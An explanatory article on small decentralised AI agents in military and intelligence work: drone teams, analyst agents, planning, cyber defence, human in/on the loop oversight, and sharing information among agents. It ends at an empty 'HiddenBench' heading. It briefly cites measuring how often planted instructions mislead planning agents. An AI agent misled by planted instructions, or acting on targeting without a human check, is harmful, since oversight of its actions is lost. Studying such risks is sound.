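# Small decentralised AI agents in defence and intelligence: uses, oversight, accountability and security

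## What a small decentralised agent is

A small decentralised agent is a computer program that works towards one narrow goal by choosing its own steps, has access to only part of the available information, and coordinates with other such programs to divide the work. Most current designs run on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. "Small" refers to the task, and often to the model and the hardware as well. For example, one agent may compare ship names in two databases, and another may steer a single camera drone. "Decentralised" describes the group, in which no single agent or program assigns work to all the others.

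Armed forces and intelligence services have reason to try such groups because they collect more than their staff can read, their radio links fail, and secrecy rules keep related information in separate places. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme of AI agents for battle management.

### Agents, chatbots and fixed programs

An agent repeatedly perceives, decides, acts and remembers. Suppose an intelligence cell wants to know which ships entered a port overnight without declaring themselves. An agent given that task queries the arrivals list, compares it with a satellite report and finds one ship that is not on the list. It then uses that result to choose its next step, perhaps searching last week's reports for a ship of the same length, instead of following a sequence written beforehand.

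*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's loop in three equations. At step t the agent holds a history hₜ, which begins with the task. A decision rule π, supplied by the language model, picks an action from that history, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment E returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ). The agent adds both to its history, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ), and repeats the loop. The history serves as memory. When it becomes longer than the text the model can take in at one time, the program removes part of it.

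A simple chatbot runs its model once to answer each question, using only the text it is given and what it learned in training. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how laws define these systems, likewise separates chatbots from agents by whether the model runs once or repeatedly in a loop with tools. Many products with a chat window now run such a loop, so a product's name is little help in telling which kind it is.

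Fixed programs can also run in a loop and act unattended, but a programmer has chosen their steps in advance. A script that compares the arrivals list with the satellite report every hour can run correctly for years, then fail when someone renames a column. This rigidity is useful because a tester can work out beforehand what the script will do. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) excludes narrow rule-based programs and single-turn chat without memory from its scope. It also distinguishes between the model, the agent (the model together with its memory, its tools and the code that runs the loop) and the deployed system of agents, operators and organisation. The distinction matters because a good score for the model is weak evidence of how the deployed system will perform.

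The idea of an agent is older than language models. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed four properties: an agent operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative towards a goal. They feared that "agent" could become a "noise" term. Swarm research contributed the idea that a group can organise itself without a coordinator. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, traces this idea to work on simple robots that organised themselves by interacting with their nearest neighbours. Each machine follows a few local rules, and the overall pattern emerges from their interactions without any machine holding a plan of it. Results from swarm research apply only partly to language-model agents, because swarm machines are usually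 all of one type and exchange signals in a fixed format, whereas language-model agents often send each other free text, which the receiver can misread.

### Four drones over one area

Suppose four drones have to photograph a square of 8 by 8 kilometres, with each covering 16 of the 64 square kilometres. If drone 4 crashes halfway through its quarter, 8 square kilometres remain unphotographed.

In a centralised design, a coordinator program at the ground station holds the map, assigns each drone a quarter of the area and collects progress reports. When drone 4 stops reporting, the coordinator divides the 8 square kilometres that drone left uncovered among the other three. A supervisor can see what each drone is doing in one place. The weakness is that if the coordinator fails or the link to it is jammed, every drone has only its last orders to follow.

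A decentralised group of drones has no central program that assigns the work. Each drone announces the strip it will fly next, and all of them follow the same rule for clashes, for example that the nearer drone takes the strip and the lower number wins a tie. If drones 1 and 2 claim the same strip, they exchange distances, and if drone 2 is nearer, drone 1 picks another. If drone 4 is silent for an agreed period, the other three divide its strips by the same rule. Some designs instead use small auctions, in which agents bid for tasks. A person can still command the group by choosing the area and the limits, while the drones decide only how to divide the work.

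Independent agents also fly side by side, and each may be as capable as any drone in the other arrangements, but they do not settle conflicts with one another. The 8 square kilometres, an eighth of the whole area, stay unmapped until a person notices. If a truck drives from one quarter into the next, the drones may report it to the ground station as two trucks. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* uses a similar mapping example and contrasts a swarm that leaves the gap unfilled with a "self-healing" swarm that redistributes the work.

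Agents that analyse intelligence can be arranged in the same ways as those that fly aircraft. Four might cover one port, with one each reading intercepted radio traffic, satellite reports, shipping records and local news. A coordinator could tell each agent what to look for and merge the answers. In a decentralised group, the agent reading shipping records could notify the agent reading satellite reports that the ship it had just identified was in dry dock that night, and the two would have to resolve the contradiction. Agents working independently would produce four separate summaries and leave the contradiction unresolved.

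People often call a group of agents "decentralised" if it has no coordinator, whether or not its members communicate, but the two kinds of group perform differently in tests. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and several kinds of group the same tools and a matched computing budget. In the independent groups, a final step joined the agents' answers together without comparing them. In the decentralised groups, the agents debated in rounds. On a test of finding information scattered across many web pages, the independent groups scored 35 per cent below a single agent, while the decentralised groups scored 9.2 per cent above it. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the independent groups scored 70 per cent below a single agent and the decentralised groups 41.5 per cent below. The models date from 2025 and earlier, and the agents worked on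 web pages and a game, so the percentages are weak evidence about drones. The ordering is better evidence, since the independent groups did worse on both tests. The test conditions also favoured decentralised groups, because every agent could message every other, whereas drones in the field with weak radios may reach only their neighbours.

Real systems mix these forms. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical coalition in which each ally runs its own agents and a coalition-level coordinator combines their outputs. Such a system is centralised at the coalition level but could be decentralised within each country's part, so a buyer has to ask how each level is organised.

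### Three shortages under one name

"Limited data" can mean that a model was trained on little data, that an agent has access to little information, or that an agent can send little of the information it has. All three are common at the front line and on classified networks, for different reasons.

Training data is scarce at the front because the opponent keeps changing. No one has thousands of labelled pictures of a vehicle that appeared last month. Camouflage, deception and electronic warfare can also distort what a system observes, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Classified networks may hold many examples, but the makers of the models cannot get them. Pentagon guidance on software development, in force since 8 September 2026, bars developers from putting non-public information into generative AI services unless those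 services are approved and run on the department's own systems. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, approved suppliers must also guarantee by contract not to use government data to train public or outside models.

Local information is what one agent has from its own sensors, its own files and the messages it has received. A drone's camera covers the ground beneath it but not the far side of a hill. On a classified network, permissions limit the agent to some files and not others. In the coalition example, each ally's system works under its own classification rules and passes on summaries in ordinary language, so a detail that a summary omits never reaches the other agents. Kim and colleagues identify this as a general drawback of groups, because members must condense their information into messages and some of it is lost. Designers sometimes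 accept that loss deliberately, since an agent cannot leak a file it never held.

If a drone's camera produces 5 megabits of video a second and its contested radio link carries 50 kilobits a second, one minute of video takes 100 minutes to send. A 200-byte text message saying "two trucks, heading north" with a grid reference takes about 0.03 seconds. The drone therefore has to interpret the video itself and send only its conclusions, which the receiver cannot check against the video.

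Jamming and distance make slow or unreliable communication links normal at the front. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) gave communications-degraded and communications-denied environments as a reason for interest in autonomous weapons. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian munition, the V2U, that can operate where radio control is impossible. Classified networks may have fast cables, but organisations keep networks of different secrecy levels apart, and files usually have to pass a check before crossing between them, which slows the transfer.

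Fixing one shortage rarely helps with another. Ten thousand more training pictures will not let drone 1 see what drone 3 sees, and a stronger radio will not help a model recognise a type of vehicle missing from its training data. One shortage can also cause another, as when a poor link leaves every drone with only its own view.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If a scout drone with a human in the loop found a truck and had to descend for a closer look, it would send a request and circle until someone agreed. With a human on the loop, it would descend without waiting for approval, and the operator could call it back.

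The terms "on the loop" and "out of the loop" come from debates about weapons. In the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023), operators on the loop can monitor and halt a weapon's engagement of a target, while "out of the loop" refers to weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. These are working terms and, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out, not universally agreed legal categories. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, whose text appears in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Four mapping drones or four analyst programs therefore fall outside it, but someone still has to decide whether they need approval for each step.

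The same machine can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop, so inspecting the hardware would not reveal which rule applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, uses the American company Anduril's Altius drones as an example. The drones can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which puts a human in the loop.

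Both forms of control need a working link. If the link fails, a drone that needs approval to act has to wait or turn back, which is safe but may make it useless. A drone that may act unless someone stops it carries on, and the person on the loop can no longer see what it is doing or stop it. Whoever chooses between the two for an area where signals are jammed has to decide in advance what the agent will do without a link.

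### What officials and vendors mean by "agentic"

The term "agentic" is widely used but has no agreed meaning. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), a survey from a Pentagon information centre, lists Thunderforge, a project for AI-supported planning of military operations, in the same table of agentic tools as Asana Intelligence, a product for managing office projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) takes its definition from a vendor, IBM, which describes a system that reaches a specific goal with limited supervision. At the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies, the term generally refers to several coordinated agents, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. A single program that searches a port's records would therefore count as agentic under the Congressional Research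 Service's definition but probably not under the OECD's.

*Lost in Definition*, a January 2026 brief by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen of the Washington think tank CSIS, compares vendors' definitions of an agent on seven features, including memory, planning, learning and the need for a language model. Only autonomy is common to all the definitions, and the companies differ even on that. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey appears to count them as rudimentary agents. CSIS expects this to cause trouble in procurement, because a supplier can meet a tender that asks only for "agentic capabilities" with a chatbot, or with a system that has more freedom to act than the buyer realised. The prediction is plausible, but it rests on published definitions, and the brief gives no case of a purchase that went wrong in this way.

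One paper proposes classifying a system by its place in the workflow (whether it produces options, routes information or carries out decisions) and by its authority, meaning the actions it may take without asking a person, instead of by whether it has the features of an agent. Four further questions concern the system's human and machine teammates, who answers for its actions, how earlier design choices shape its outputs, and which human routines it disrupts. The paper's reason is that much of the risk arises in the organisation around the software. A planning assistant may pass every technical test and still shorten the staff's debate over a plan, or leave it unclear whether an officer or the system is responsible for a bad one.

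The Pentagon already classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). CSIS in effect extends this approach to planning and intelligence software, which Just Security finds the existing categories do not clearly cover.

*Mind the Gap* focuses instead on an agent's technical components. It argues that rules based on loose definitions cannot govern the parts that make an agent autonomous: its standing instructions, its permissions to call other programs, the closed environment it runs in and the code that directs its loop. Both proposals are needed. A form stating that an analyst agent may read shipping records but may not send reports has no effect until someone sets the permissions to match, and a list of permissions does not tell a commander whose job has changed.

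Classifying agents by authority also creates work for the user. If a commander lets the four analyst programs send their reports without review, the programs move into a different class even though their code is unchanged, and someone has to notice the change and order new tests.

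## Choosing which defence and intelligence jobs to give to groups of agents

Supporters say groups of agents work faster than a human staff, survive the loss of a member, keep working when the radio link fails, and let a force buy many cheap units instead of a few expensive ones. How much each benefit matters depends on the job. Cyber defenders mostly want speed, whereas someone who sends drones over defended ground expects to lose some and needs the rest to carry on. For most jobs, ministries and companies have published aims and contract values but few trial results, so a buyer has to judge the likely benefits from how the work is structured and from tests on civilian tasks.

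### Sensors and intelligence analysis

In cross-cueing, a cheap sensor that detects something unusual triggers a closer look by a better one. An agent attached to a ground microphone might detect an engine and signal the agent controlling a camera to turn it towards the sound. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, propose running such agents close to the sensors so that alerts do not have to wait for a distant analyst. They write for Scale AI, the American vendor developing the systems they recommend, and they give no trial results.

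A group of cameras can still check contacts faster than one camera. Suppose a radar reports 200 contacts in a night and a camera needs two minutes to examine each. One camera takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, while four cameras sharing the list take 1 hour and 40 minutes, because each contact can be examined independently. However, cross-cueing cannot recover what the first sensor missed. If a microphone detects 80 per cent of passing vehicles and a camera confirms 95 per cent of those, the pair reports 76 per cent of the vehicles. This is fewer than the microphone would report alone, but the pair raises fewer false alarms.

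In intelligence analysis, agents read reports, compare them and draft assessments. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues for continuous analysis because a finished report starts to go out of date immediately. Analysts and software could instead keep revising a store of structured judgements and use it to produce forecasts as numerical probabilities. In a passage quoted by Friar and Payne, Scale AI promises agents that constantly watch for new information and relay it to a human overseer. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* accepts that AI summarises well and assesses situations almost instantly, but argues that its ability to predict events in complex settings is severely limited. The two positions are partly compatible, since a group of agents that keeps a file on a port up to date could be useful even if nobody should rely on its forecast of a surprise attack.

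One small public test went badly. Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, described a team of agents that he built as a weekend project to apply structured analytical techniques. These are methods for reducing bias, such as listing rival explanations and trying to refute each one, and they normally take a trained group of people a long time. His design had six roles:

- An interviewer agent questioned the customer and broke the request into smaller questions.
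- A planner matched those questions to sources, each with a trust score.
- A collector fetched material word for word, without knowing the main question, so that it could not look for a preferred answer.
- A coordinator chose the techniques.
- Analyst agents generated scenarios, attacked them and could ask for more material.
- A reporter wrote the result for the customer.

Dimyanoglu concluded that the system did not work. It was one person's weekend project, so its failure does not establish what a funded agency could achieve. But the design was careful, with safeguards against biased collection and dependence on one source, so the failure suggests that giving agents sensible roles does not guarantee sound analysis. The system was also only partly decentralised, because the coordinator decided which analysts to use.

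### Planning and battle management

Planning agents gather information, draft several courses of action and test them in simulated battles. The best-known programme is Thunderforge. According to Friar and Payne, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025, and the company was preparing a first deployment with US Indo-Pacific Command. Tadross and Jonker say a military plan now takes two years to write and is often obsolete by the time it is printed. They want agents to run thousands of simulations overnight, which they still described as a future capability in January 2026.

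Simulations suit parallel work because each can run without waiting for the others. However, an error in a shared assumption affects every run. If a thousand runs use the same estimate that an opponent has fuel for three days, when it has enough for ten, their results will all be wrong even though they agree.

The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched on 25 June 2026, has wider aims. It is the second of seven projects under the department's AI strategy. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads it with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and the southern Americas, and MeriTalk lists military decision-making and "predictive targeting" as its first uses. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders structured options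 within seconds, while people keep authority over targeting. At the launch, officials promised rigorous testing but reported no results. They also called it an "interoperable network" but did not explain whether a central coordinator assigns the work, so it is unclear whether the network is decentralised.

Speed matters when targets move. If a missile launcher moves every 30 minutes and the staff needs an hour to propose a response, every proposal arrives too late. Suppose the staff spends 20 of those 60 minutes collecting information and writing options, and 40 checking them and deciding. Agents that cut the first part to ten seconds bring the total to about 40 minutes, which is still too slow. To save more time, the command has to shorten the human check, which officials have promised to preserve. Critics can therefore argue that producing options "within seconds" either speeds up only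 a small part of the process or puts pressure on the people meant to control it. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, also noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

Researchers at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology have designed, but not built, a planning system for all three of the country's armed services. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a central coordinating agent that splits a request and passes the parts to specialised agents, each with limited tools and data. These agents may assess a threat, compare forces or suggest electronic countermeasures. A person must approve anything that could affect operational or weapon systems, and the design excludes attacks by the agents themselves.

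The test that Braga and colleagues propose is more useful to a buyer than any evidence of benefit in their proposal. They would run a prototype in a simulated joint exercise and measure how much sooner it produces options than the current human process, and how well those options match ones that experts had chosen. They would also record how many recommendations come with complete evidence, how often planted instructions mislead the agents, how often people override a recommendation, and how long approval takes. If a programme publishes only the time saved, readers can't tell whether the faster options are any good.

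### Cyber defence

In cyber defence, agents watch network traffic, investigate alerts and may block an intruder. The claimed benefit is again speed, and it is stronger here because an automated attack can change its methods while a human analyst is still reading the first alert. In April 2026, the US Army invited 14 senior executives from technology and cybersecurity companies to an exercise at the Pentagon. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, written by the Army's press office and published by EIN Presswire, describes an imagined adversary whose AI attacks adapted faster than people could respond. Such an exercise can clarify what a defender would need, but it is not proof that agents meet that need, because the scenario assumed the speed gap and several participating companies sell cyber defences.

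The Army has two efforts at different stages. One is Task Force Lexington, which Army Cyber Command set up in April 2026. It began with agents for a few roles, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had "mapped out" a complete team of agents for protecting networks, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The task force first trains agents in a sandbox, an isolated test area where mistakes cannot reach working systems. It then lets them into the Army's part of the Pentagon network and gradually loosens their limits. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that none of the agents had "strayed", but he gave no figures with this claim for accuracy, speed or tasks completed. The claim also covers only agents under close supervision, since MeriTalk (2026) quotes him as saying that a human remains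 in the loop for all work, with daily checks.

Project Griffin is meant to take the next step, from detecting an attack to responding. In October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The Army had received 108 submissions. It describes an ecosystem of agents, but MeriTalk reports that the solicitation was for an "Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node", a central component that makes the decisions. The pilot therefore will not give buyers experience with decentralised defence.

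One performance figure for this work has appeared in public. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that its existing monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent, according to The Vanguard USA, citing the magazine *National Defense*. That figure doesn't show what would happen if agents acted on every alert. If 100 of a million network events in a day are malicious, and the system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, it raises about 1,090 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. An agent that cut off a computer at every alert would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. Whoever judges Griffin should ask what the false-alarm rate is and how much damage a mistaken response could do. Eubank said it is an open question whether people are ready to let an agent take action.

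Outside the Army, the company Wraithwatch says it has won a $30 million contract to protect several federal agencies with agents that "swarm, hunt, and correlate" across security data (Daigle, 2026, *Cyberdefense company to leverage AI tools for U.S. federal agencies*). The contract is more than ten times the size of the Griffin pilot, which is some evidence of demand but doesn't show how many attacks the agents stop.

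### Logistics and drone teams

Logistics agents could forecast demand for spare parts, track stocks and suggest routes for supply convoys. Braga and colleagues include route advice that sets out the risks of each option, and they allow agents more freedom with non-sensitive administrative data than with weapons. EIN Presswire reports that the US Army's Project ARIA, which followed an exercise in September 2025, has AI-driven supply chain management as one of its three lines of work. The stated hope is to deliver useful AI faster. Neither this project nor the work of Braga and colleagues has yet shown a measured saving in fuel, time or parts.

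Logistics work divides well by depot or route until two agents need the same stock. If a depot has ten pumps and three agents each see all ten on the list, each may promise four to its own unit, making twelve in total. A single program with one stock ledger avoids this error without negotiation, so a logistics office should ask what a group of agents would add to the ledger it already has.

The case for the other benefits is strongest for drone teams. Reports from Ukraine describe small groups of drones that choose among themselves which one strikes. If accurate, this would be decentralised coordination in combat, with a clear use where jamming cuts off the operator. However, the reports do not establish how often the method succeeds or whether the same drones would have done worse with separate pilots. According to Edwards, the Pentagon had selected 25 companies by June 2026 for Crucible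 2, a stage of its Swarm Forge project. That number reflects industry interest but does not measure performance.

Whether a team can complete its mission after losing members depends on how many the job requires. Suppose one expensive drone has a 10 per cent chance of being shot down, and so completes its mission 90 per cent of the time. Four cheap drones each face the same risk. If any three can finish the work, the team succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the job needs all four, it succeeds only 66 per cent of the time, less often than the single drone. Cheap drones may also be slower or less protected, and so easier to shoot down. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being lost, even the team that can spare a member succeeds only 65 per cent of the time.

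These calculations assume that each drone is lost independently. But one jammer or software fault could bring down all four, and then the spare would not help. A supplier who claims that a group can survive losses should therefore state how many members the task needs, what risk each one faces and which single event could disable several of them.

### Jobs that split and jobs that do not

The most extensive measurements come from civilian work. Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations of models and designs on six tests, comparing single agents with independent, decentralised, centrally coordinated and hybrid groups. Independent agents did worse than decentralised ones on web search and Minecraft planning. Across all the tests, groups scored on average 0.3 per cent below a single agent, but results varied so much that this average does not predict how a group would do on any one job.

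Financial analysis gained the most from using groups of agents. Single agents scored 34.9 per cent and decentralised groups 60.9 per cent. Centrally coordinated groups scored 63.1 per cent, a relative improvement of 80.8 per cent over single agents. Kim and colleagues attributed the difference to how the work divides. In a coordinated group, one agent read news and regulations, another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and ran out of steps before it had covered enough of the material.

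Dividing the work lowered scores on the Minecraft task, where even the best kind of group scored 39 per cent below a single agent. To make an object, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A group with a coordinator had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up effort that the single agent put into the task.

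A military job may contain work of both kinds. Checking 40 ports for undeclared ships resembles the financial task, because an agent can finish checking Rotterdam without knowing the result for Antwerp. Working out how one ship moved between four ports resembles the Minecraft task, because the ship's position on Tuesday limits where it could have been on Wednesday. The office that owns the job can ask how much of the work two people in separate rooms could do without speaking. If they would need to confer after every step, a group of agents probably will too.

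How well a single agent already does the job also matters. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, because there was less room for improvement but the overhead of coordination remained. On two software tests, the rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. They treat the interaction behind it as a directional pattern, because it weakened when they allowed for having only six tests. Newer models will also pass 45 per cent on more jobs. The threshold is a reason to measure a single agent's performance first, but it would be a mistake to write it into a tender as a fixed limit.

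Kim and colleagues reported that errors grew 17.2 times in independent groups, 7.8 times in decentralised groups and 4.4 times in groups with a central coordinator. These factors are estimates, from the record of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It is therefore a misreading to argue against military agents on the grounds that independent groups give 17 times as many wrong answers. Measured by tasks failed, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Groups whose members or coordinator checked one another's work made on average 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, which supports building in a check between agents.

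The six tests also provide little evidence that a decentralised group analyses better than one with a coordinator. On average across the tests, decentralised groups solved 47.7 per cent of tasks, single agents 46.6 per cent and centrally coordinated groups 46.3 per cent. The argument for removing the coordinator is therefore mainly that the group could keep working after losing links or members, but the tests did not include such losses.

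The evidence on cheap units is mixed. In a web search test, decentralised teams that mixed strong and weak models did about as well as teams of only strong models, or better. In another comparison, mixing gained only two percentage points, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that to the stronger member. Kim and colleagues also found that the number of reasoning turns grows faster than the group. Their fitted curve predicts 7.2 turns for one agent, about 69 for a group of six and 157 for a group of ten. On a fixed budget, agents in groups of more than three or four had too little left for their own reasoning. Ten cheap agents can therefore cost more to run than one expensive agent, unless they seldom have to communicate.

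### What a chain of hand-offs loses

When agents work in sequence, small failure rates accumulate. Suppose a report passes through ten hand-offs, and each preserves everything the next agent needs 98 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. Nearly one report in five therefore loses something the next agent needs, even though every supplier can truthfully claim 98 per cent reliability. At 95 per cent per hand-off, only 60 per cent of reports arrive intact. To deliver 95 per cent of reports intact, each hand-off must work about 99.5 per cent of the time.

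Removing hand-offs between agents is often easier than making each one more reliable. Dimyanoglu's six roles need at least five hand-offs from interviewer to reporter. If each succeeded 98 per cent of the time, all five would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, and every return to the collector for more material adds further hand-offs. Combining the planner with the collector would remove one hand-off, but it would also give the collector access to the main question, which could bias its search. The designer has to weigh that risk against the risk of losing a detail in the hand-off.

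The calculation assumes that failures occur independently, that any one failure spoils the result and that nobody corrects it. If a check after each hand-off catches and corrects half of the failures, the success rate over ten steps rises from 82 to 90 per cent. If every agent fails on the same difficult reports, fewer reports fail in total, but the later agents are no help in catching the failures. The 98 per cent rate is also unlikely to hold through the whole chain. Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents did worse on longer tasks as they forgot context and their errors accumulated. The tester should therefore measure the whole chain and use the multiplication only as a warning.

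Parallel work fails differently because one agent's mistake leaves the other results intact. If ten agents each check a different port with 98 per cent reliability, they get 9.8 ports right on average, though the chance that all ten are right is still 82 per cent. The system is therefore much more useful to a customer who can use nine correct answers than to one who needs a single conclusion based on all ten.

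### The comparison with one well-equipped agent

Before buying a group of agents, an agency should test it against one well-equipped agent at equal cost. Otherwise the group may look better only because it used more computing power. Suppose four agents solve 60 of 100 old intelligence cases at $8 a case, while a single agent solves 50 at $2 a case. At $8 a case, the single agent could use a stronger model or take four times as many steps, and might then solve 65.

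The single agent and the group should receive the same cases, with known answers that the models have not seen. The single agent should have all the tools and files the group has, and the cost of each should include computing, equipment and staff time for supervision. The tester has to repeat each case, because variation between runs can hide a gain or suggest a false one. Useful results include the number of cases solved, the time taken and the seriousness of the mistakes, since a group that finds two more suspect ships may also flag ten innocent ones.

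Kim and colleagues found that single agents achieved 2.8 times as many successes per token as decentralised groups. A token is a small piece of text, and suppliers usually charge for a model by the token. The study describes its reasoning budgets as matched, so the gap presumably includes the messages that agents sent one another. A buyer should avoid this ambiguity by comparing the total cost of running each system.

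Some jobs rule out a single agent. One drone cannot photograph four places at once, and giving one agent every file may break the secrecy rules that kept the files apart. For the drone job, the tester should compare the team with the best single aircraft that the same money buys, and should remove a drone or jam the link during the trial if the supplier claims that the team can cope with it. Where secrecy is the obstacle, the tester should compare the decentralised group with one that has a central coordinator and follows the same access rules. Every comparison should also include the present staff and, for regular work, a fixed program.

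| Job | What can run in parallel | What ties the parts together | Fair rival at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Examining separate contacts | Two sensors reporting the same vehicle | One agent controlling all the sensors |
| Intelligence analysis | Reading separate sources or ports | Weighing evidence for one conclusion | One agent with all permitted files |
| Planning | Running simulations | A plan in which each step depends on the last | One planning agent with the same simulator |
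| Cyber defence | Investigating unrelated alerts | An attack that moves between computers | One agent with a view of the whole network |
| Logistics | Forecasting for separate depots | Shared stock, roads and vehicles | A fixed program with one stock ledger |
| Drone teams | Searching separate areas | Choosing who strikes or replaces a lost drone | One better aircraft, or drones with a coordinator |

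Some parts of a job can suit a group while others suit a single agent. An intelligence cell could have four agents search 40 ports in parallel, then pass their findings, with the original records attached, to one agent that reconstructs the ship's route. This keeps the search fast and leaves the reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones to a single agent. If a single agent matches the group even on the search, the cell should use it for the whole job, because there are then no messages between agents to secure and only one trace to read when something goes wrong.

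## Deciding what each agent knows

An office that has chosen to use a group of agents must then decide which files, sensor feeds and messages each agent may read. It can give every agent everything, or give each one only what its task requires. Agents that share too little may miss an answer they could reach by combining their information, but if they share everything, an adversary who breaks into one machine can read all of it.

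### What dividing the information saves

Suppose four analyst agents each collect ten files. For every agent to hold all 40, each has to send its ten files to the other three. That takes 120 transfers, and more whenever a file changes.

Reading the extra material also takes more reasoning. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent an error code and another a table of 1,024 repair decisions. A model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when it received the whole table in compressed form. It answered all 25 when the agent with the code asked first and got back a single entry. It also answered all 25 from the full table once its reasoning limit was eight times as high.

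Division also limits what an adversary gains by capturing an agent, whether by recovering a crashed drone or breaking into a server. Suppose each of the four analyst agents has a 10 per cent chance of capture, independently of the others. The adversary then has about a 34 per cent chance of capturing at least one. If every agent holds all 40 files, one capture exposes them all. If each holds only its own ten, the adversary has to capture all four to get every file, and the chance of that is 0.01 per cent. But dividing the files this way also means that the group loses ten of them with each captured agent. Storing every file with two agents is a compromise, since one capture then exposes 20 files but the group loses none.

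Intelligence services already divide information among people. Under the need-to-know rule, people may open a file only if they have the right security clearance and need the file for their job. An agent that reads only its own part of the information fits this rule easily. An agent that reads everything needs permission for every compartment, and anyone who reads its answers or its trace may need the same permission.

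### Sites X and Y

The argument against dividing information among agents is that the group may never put together what its members jointly know. Suppose four analyst agents have to judge whether a missile launcher is at site X or site Y. All four know the same three facts pointing to X. Each also knows one fact pointing to Y that the others don't: an intercepted call, a fuel delivery, a heat image or a road closure. If all the facts carry equal weight, each agent sees three facts for X and one for Y, so all four vote for X. If they pooled their facts, they would have four for Y and three for X.

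Talking does not necessarily correct the error. If each agent lists everything it knows, the group receives twelve mentions of facts for X and four of facts for Y, and an agent that counts mentions becomes surer of the wrong site. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) discusses an alternative that requires less communication, in which agents exchange only their proposed actions. Here, the agents would send four messages proposing X.

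The agents could instead exchange probabilities. Suppose the two sites start out equally likely, each fact doubles the odds of the site it points to, and the facts bear on the question independently. Each agent then has odds of 2³ to 2, or 4 to 1, for X, and reports 80 per cent. Averaging the four reports gives 80 per cent for X, and multiplying the four odds gives 256 to 1. Both methods count the shared facts four times. The shared facts alone give odds of 8 to 1, so the correction is to divide by 8 three times:

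4⁴ / 8³ = 256 / 512 = 1/2

The odds are now 2 to 1 for Y, a probability of 67 per cent. Chu and Shen call this corrected Bayesian pooling. In their monitoring task, where three agents each read one unreliable sensor, the method recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings with both sizes of the main model they tested. It is attractive for secret work because each agent reveals only a percentage, not the underlying fact.

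Pooling probabilities fails when facts are informative only in combination. Suppose one agent knows which fuel the launcher burns and another knows which fuel reached site Y, with two fuels equally likely. Each agent reports a 50 per cent chance of a match, whatever it has seen, so the two reports cannot be combined to recover the answer. On a similar task, matching orders to products, Chu and Shen found that agents got 44 of 60 answers right by pooling probabilities and all 60 right by passing on the specifications. A designer therefore has to ask whether the agents' private facts are informative separately or only together before choosing what the agents may send.

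### HiddenBench

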